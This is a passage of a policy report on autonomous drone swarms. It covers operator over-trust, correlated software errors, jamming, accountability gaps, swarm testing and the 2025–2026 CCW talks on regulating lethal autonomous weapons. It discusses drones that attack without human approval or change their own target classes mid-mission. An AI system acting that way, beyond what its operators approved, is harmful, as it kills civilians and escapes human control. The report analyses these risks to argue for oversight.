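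The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers would not identify aircraft differently, but training and fear could change how much soldiers trust a machine. If the pattern holds for soldiers, short training courses are a concern. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use self-guiding drones in half an hour to a day, which may give them confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails.

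Better software could also make operators less careful. Suppose the drones make *N* proposals, a share *p* of them is correct, and the operator approves a share *m* of the false ones. The number of wrong attacks is then

*N* × (1 − *p*) × *m*

If a detector proposes 96 targets with a precision of 32 percent, about 65 of them are false. A suspicious operator who approves 5 percent of those false targets would authorize about three wrong attacks. At a precision of 78 percent, only about 21 are false, but an operator who has learned to trust the software and approves 20 percent of them would authorize about four. These approval rates are invented, but they show why an army needs to test the detector and the operator together. It could mix known false targets into exercises and count how many the operators approve.

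### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Some Chinese military writers expect autonomous systems to outperform people in specific missions, since machines do not get tired or frightened. That may become true for narrow tasks such as telling a tank from a truck. But comparing average error rates is not enough, because copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake.

If 96 soldiers each make one decision and each has an independent 5 percent chance of error, they make about five mistakes on average, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. If 96 drones instead share software that always errs in 5 percent of places and never elsewhere, they also average about five mistakes per mission, but 19 missions out of 20 have none and the other has 96. Horowitz and Scharre warn of this danger, that a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

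Soldiers can also make the same mistake together, such as when a whole unit receives the same wrong map. Drones would rarely all fail together, because they see different vehicles from different angles. Even so, drones are more likely than soldiers to share an error, and the difference is large enough to justify having someone check the first few targets before the rest of a swarm attacks.

The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no formula for "excessive". The group Article 36 also objects that an accurate detector does not settle that question, because it is a moral judgement that people must make.

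### What does jamming justify?

Jamming is the best practical argument against requiring a person to control a drone until impact, and Horowitz and Scharre's thrown rock supports it.

Jamming is a much better reason to give drones terminal guidance than to let them choose their own targets. When a drone loses its link and then attacks a marked truck, it is attacking a target that a person chose moments earlier. A drone that loses contact and then searches for half an hour has to choose the target itself.

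A drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target could fly home or keep searching without attacking. Some missions would then fail, which an army that is losing a battle may not accept. It could instead allow attacks without a link only in areas where it expects almost no civilians. That would preserve much of the military benefit, provided the drones could still determine their location.

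### Can people exercise control before launch?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Roorda's argument that nobody needs to take part in the final attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Commanders would then use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and they would be to blame if they used it elsewhere.

The two philosophers agree that control does not require someone to act just before the attack, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, whether enemies could tamper with its software, how well its operators are trained and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. Commanders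 may be unable to consider all this even if a rule requires them to.

With a swarm, a general would also need to know what the drones do when they lose contact with one another. Better training would help, and so would designs that let commanders check a system's limits before using it. In some cases, neither would be enough. For example, if a Swarm Forge drone changes its own target classes during a mission, it may no longer behave as it did when the commander approved it.

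### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Responsibility could end up with nobody. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but assume the commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate its abilities. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the system fails the tracing condition even though nobody meant any harm.

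Responsibility for a drone swarm could easily be split among several companies. One may supply the drones, another the detector and a third the software that divides the work among them. If a lost message sends two drones to the same vehicle, and the second kills people helping the crew injured by the first, each company could truthfully report that its own part worked as designed.

An army could declare the commander responsible for everything a swarm does, which would at least discourage careless launches. Horowitz and Scharre want a clearly identifiable person to make the decision to use lethal force, and they note that commanders can be accountable without pulling the trigger themselves. But criminal courts normally consider what the accused knew and intended, so a conviction would be hard to obtain, and perhaps unfair, if nobody had told the commander about a fault in the drones. The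 rule works only if companies must disclose known failures and commanders may refuse systems they do not understand.

### Can a swarm surprise its operator?

Swarm Forge calls for emergent behaviour, according to DefenseScoop, but such behaviour is hard to test. If each drone can scout, jam, act as a decoy or attack, four drones can divide these roles in 256 ways. For 96 drones, the number has 58 digits, so nobody can test every combination.

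An operator who cannot predict every movement may still keep meaningful control if the drones are guaranteed not to attack outside a set area, after a time limit or against a forbidden class of target. A small, separate program on each drone could check these rules before every attack, however complicated the swarm's behaviour is. Testers could examine this program much more thoroughly than the rest of the software.

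This is a good solution, but it depends on the drones' sensors. Drones that hold formation by tracking their neighbours' positions can drift as a group without any change in the gaps between them. If jamming also gives them all a false satellite position, every drone could pass the area check while flying over the next village. The program would also rely on the detector to recognise forbidden targets. It is also hard to coordinate a limit on the total number of attacks without radio, although ten single-use drones can carry out at most ten attacks.

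### Does rivalry force both sides to remove the person?

The Wall Street Journal reports that commanders are under pressure to hand more of the fighting to machines because each side wants an advantage. Armies generally don't want weapons they cannot control, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, but they may accept less control to keep up with others.

Suppose removing the person gives an army a speed advantage worth *s* but causes extra mistakes that do it harm equal to *c*. If *s* is larger than *c*, each army does better by removing the person, whatever its rival does. But if both do so, their speed advantages cancel out and each is left with the harm *c*, so both are worse off than if they had kept people in charge.

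This trap exists only if the advantage of speed outweighs the harm from mistakes. It probably does in missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. For drones hunting vehicles, a unit could gain most of the speed by having five people check targets instead of one. Mistakes also harm the army using the drones, because it wastes drones that hit tractors and loses friendly tanks that its drones hit. Some PLA writers oppose giving software the final decision for similar reasons.

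Heavy jamming increases the advantage of letting drones attack without human approval, because even a large number of operators can't approve targets without a link. Secrecy adds to the pressure to remove human approval, because neither side can tell from the other's footage whether a person approved the targets. Either army might therefore stop requiring approval because it wrongly believes its rival already has.

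## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict already applies to them, and the governments that meet in Geneva have repeatedly accepted this. They disagree about whether to add to that law. On 21 November 2026, after more than twelve years of talks, they agreed to spend two more years drawing up rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

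### What the law already requires

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, attackers have three main duties. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These duties fall on people, so the legal question is whether an officer can fulfil them by releasing a group of drones that will attack any armoured vehicle in a marked area for the next half hour.

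Under the rule of distinction, the officer may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a pickup truck that qualifies because it is carrying ammunition may stop qualifying once it is unloaded, although it looks the same to a detector. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to assume that they are, and a detector's confidence score does not measure that kind of doubt.

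The protocol also forbids bombarding a town as if several separate military objectives in it were a single target. An officer who draws a box around a town and releases drones into it comes close to doing this. But the drones aim at individual vehicles, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the ban applies.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. With a group of drones, the officer has to estimate both before launch. Suppose the officer expects the drones to destroy eight tanks and harm at most two civilians, and judges that acceptable. Seven of the tanks turn out to be in fields, but the eighth is parked next to a queue outside a bakery. The officer cannot use the estimate for the whole mission to judge the eighth strike, and drones that recognise only vehicles will not react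 to the queue.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. An army that could have had five people checking the targets of 96 drones will find it hard to argue that checking was not feasible. It has a better argument if heavy jamming cuts the link between the drones and their operators, but then nobody can call off the attack if a bus carrying civilians arrives.

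China must also review new weapons under the protocol, and the United States does so under its own policy, but no outside body checks these reviews. For a group of drones, reviewers would need test results for the whole group, including what it does when the drones lose contact with each other.

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that these rules are enough, and the rules do forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But they give the officer no numerical limit on the size of the marked area, the length of the drones' search or the number of attacks. Negotiators in Geneva have tried to produce something more specific.

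### From expert meetings to a draft

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include China, Russia and the United States, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may join. In its 2018 report, the group affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*.

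Eleven guiding principles followed in 2019. They repeat both points and add that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review new weapons, consider the risk that terrorists acquire them and avoid holding back peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding, and they are so general that the officer who approves each target and the officer who marks an area can both claim to follow them.

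The group's instructions then gradually became more ambitious. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In 2023 they asked for a set of elements of an instrument (the building blocks of a future agreement), "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it over the next two years. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* mentions a request to finish preferably before the end of 2025, but the group needed until September 2026.

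### Prohibited weapons and regulated weapons

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, separates weapons that states may never use from weapons they may use under conditions. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The prohibited weapons include those that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any others that nobody could use lawfully. The draft also forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This last ban depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, so drones that could be lawful in empty country could be unlawful at the edge of a town.

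All other autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Those in charge limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including through machine learning during the mission.
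- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself, or both.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures fit the marked area well, but the draft sets no maximum for any of them. It also only recommends them, using the word "should", while it states the prohibitions as obligations.

Two of the draft's measures would directly affect the drones in this report. A Swarm Forge drone that changed its own target classes through "in-field learning" would conflict with the third measure. A drone that disarms itself ten minutes after losing its link would satisfy the fourth but fail China's test for acceptable weapons, which accounts for jamming less realistically than the draft does.

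The word "meaningful", which campaigners use, does not appear in the December draft. The UN's disarmament office lists an event held alongside the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

### What the September report kept

The chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a custom that lets diplomats finish after midnight but officially count it as the last day.

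According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others weakened the report's text by insisting on changes to widely supported passages. The report still describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and still says that lawful use requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, not all international law.

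Removing reliability from the text matters most for target recognition, because officers can anticipate the effects of a group of drones only if developers have already measured the detector's error rate. States could still argue that the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects implies such tests, but the text no longer explicitly requires them.

The July draft already lacked two rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers indispensable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target profile represents people. It doubts that such weapons could be used against people in any realistic combat situation without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because some of those people may be wounded or surrendering.

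The ICRC's other proposal would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would exclude objects that are only temporarily put to military use, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Under this rule, nobody could add pickup trucks to an autonomous swarm's target list, however many the enemy was using. That would be a real military disadvantage, but it would also prevent the kind of mistake the Swarm Forge drones made with the white Chevrolets.

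Not every state that accepted the report reads it as a restriction. Shortly before its adoption, Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition software. Türkiye wanted the text to remain a description of what states agree on and not become the basis of a treaty.

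### How China and the United States voted

UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but the votes are public. All members vote on them first in the Assembly's First Committee and then in the full Assembly.

In November 2023 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against it, China abstained, and the United States did neither. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

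In December 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes this as a First Committee vote. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed the resolution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against it, but it is unclear whether China voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

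The United States changed its vote partly because the later texts were stronger. The 2023 resolution was mainly a request for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. But American policy seems to have changed too, because the United States also opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, which provided for little more than informal discussions.

### Five days in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, asked delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating one. The Red Cross wanted negotiations in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

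Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The two counts may use different standards, but both are a majority of the convention's 128 parties.

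Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, since existing law already applied in full. He said that human control was important but that each state should choose its own form of it. He also claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law. More precise weapons could spare civilians, but nobody can check his claim while armies keep their error rates secret. The United States also argues that existing law is enough.

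Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The final talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

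Under the new mandate, an expert group has two years to elaborate the instrument and can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This is progress from the 2021 mandate, which was to elaborate "possible measures". But the parties will still decide by consensus, so any of the three governments that opposed a binding mandate could block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Who called it a success?

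The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews reports that she was disappointed that quarrels over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention. Thöni also called the result a significant achievement and said the work would clarify which weapons the states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

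The Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and the physicist Max Tegmark objected that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). (This CNA is a Singaporean broadcaster, not the American research organisation.)

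Tegmark's criticism is a little too harsh, because the experts now have to produce a document and already have an agreed text to start from. But Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Those disputes are mainly political, and two more years of drafting may not change the opponents' interests.

Russia had asked for a new mandate for an expert group that would "remain a forum for discussions", and the outcome was close to that. Russia had to accept work on an instrument, but avoided any commitment that the instrument would restrict its weapons.

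### What China said

Before the conference, China's official statements supported rules in general but did not commit it to a binding treaty. In a paper to the 2025 CCW meeting, China (2025) wanted the Review Conference to comprehensively examine how states apply the convention and then decide on the way forward. Nakamitsu regretted that no such review took place.

In April 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said at the University of Geneva that rules for military AI should be made through the UN, by thorough consultation and consensus, according to People's Daily Online's *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026). In September the Chinese delegation welcomed the expert report, supported further rules within the CCW, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached through consensus.

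A mandate adopted by consensus must be acceptable to Russia and the United States, so by insisting on consensus, China could support rules in public and leave the objections to others. It may have insisted for this reason, or because it thinks a treaty without the major military powers would be useless. China has proposed prohibitions of its own, but only for a very narrow class of weapons. In November, press reports did not name it among the opponents of a binding mandate or among the seven sponsors. The parties decided by consensus, so China did not block the compromise.

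### When an update changes the weapon

Treaties have usually restricted things that inspectors or investigators can see, such as mines or lasers. But an army could deploy thousands of drones that need human approval to attack, then remove that requirement by radio on the first day of a war without changing how the drones look.

The September report partly addresses this. A few hours before adoption, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what its makers intended. A group of drones that can attack on its own therefore meets the definition even when operators approve every target.

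What a drone is capable of is less clear if it would first need an update. If the definition counts future updates, it could cover nearly every armed drone with a camera and a good processor. If it does not, an army can keep its drones outside the definition until it sends the update. The December draft recommended a new legal review for changes with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. That would clearly include removing the approval step. It should also include lowering the confidence threshold, which can add many false reports without giving the drone any new ability. But the state that made the change would decide whether the impact was significant.

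### Which drones would the definition miss?

The definition of an autonomous weapon was a main point of dispute in 2025, according to *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025). The December draft defines the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in these tasks. The later version also mentions a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The definition applies if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it.

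The table applies the December wording and the chair's explanations to five groups of drones.

| Group of drones | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks any armoured vehicle in a marked area | Yes | People chose a class, and the software picks the vehicles |
| Attacks one tank column that officers identified | Apparently not | People chose the specific group |
| Proposes targets and cannot attack without approval | No | A person intervenes each time |
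| Proposes targets but has an autonomous mode that is switched off | Yes | It is capable of attacking by itself |
| Simple drones that get targets from command software, without human approval | Probably | The software and the drones work as one combination |

This definition is much wider than China's five features, and it handles the last case better than a rule applied to each drone separately. The treatment of the tank column closely resembles Directive 3000.09 and has the same weakness, because other traffic may have mixed with the column by the time the drones arrive.

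The third row is the biggest gap because it includes the operator who has six seconds for each of 96 proposed targets. The operator intervenes every time, so the weapon falls outside the definition, however little the operator understands. Under the December draft, states should also try to prevent automation bias, but only with weapons that the definition covers. Many weapons whose operators approve a machine's proposals would therefore be exempt, even though these operators are especially prone to the bias.

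States could close the gap by regulating how many targets one person may approve in a given time, whatever they call the weapon. The law on precautions already applies to people who approve targets, but it sets no numerical limit on approvals.

### Can anyone verify a software rule?

The December draft relies mostly on states to police themselves. It encourages them to voluntarily share how they review weapons and requires each to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have been unlawful, but it doesn't provide for inspections. Türkiye said in September that the report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Other governments probably agree, since a rival that knows how a detector works can design better camouflage against it.

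Inspectors could check whether a drone's software has changed without reading the code. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. Suppose inspectors watch a test in which the drones do not attack without approval, and record the hash of the software. If they later find a different hash on a drone from the same unit, somebody has changed the program, though the change may be a harmless repair. The method works only if the drone reports the hash of the software it is actually running. Inspectors also need access to the drones that matter, which they are unlikely to get in a war.

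A state could also store a signed record of each human approval at the control station and deposit its hash with a neutral body. After a disputed strike, it could disclose the record, and the hash would show that nobody had altered it since the deposit. This would work for drones that later lose contact with the operator, because the operator approves the target beforehand. The record would prove that someone pressed a button, but not that they had time to examine the target. Deleted records would still be a problem unless the state had to account for every armed drone it launched.

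### Other ways to a treaty

States that want a treaty do not have to wait until 2028. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the conference that parties can also propose a protocol under the convention's articles. Article 8 requires the UN to call a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties agree. That takes 65 of the 128, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September. But a majority can only force the conference to meet. The conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention was adopted, so opponents could again insist on consensus.

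A treaty outside the CCW would avoid that problem. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom regards the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the subject.

China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and they would probably not join one on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still restrict the many countries that buy drones instead of developing them, and make it harder for companies to sell those countries autonomous weapons. It would do much less to limit the use of these weapons in a war between China and the United States, where the largest swarms might be used.

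China and the United States would need their own agreement for that. In November 2024 they agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A year later, under a new president, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those with AI. Russia, France and the United Kingdom also opposed the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The text linked the demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, so the American vote does not necessarily mean the United States has abandoned the 2024 position.

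A similar promise about small drones would be harder to keep, because an army might have to approve thousands of attacks a day instead of none. China and the United States could start with a narrower promise that no drone will attack a crewed ship or aircraft unless a person has approved that particular target. Ships and aircraft are easier to tell apart than trucks in a town, and the two navies meet regularly in peacetime, when a single mistaken attack could start a war. Neither side could check the other's software, but keeping the promise would be strongly in both sides' interest.
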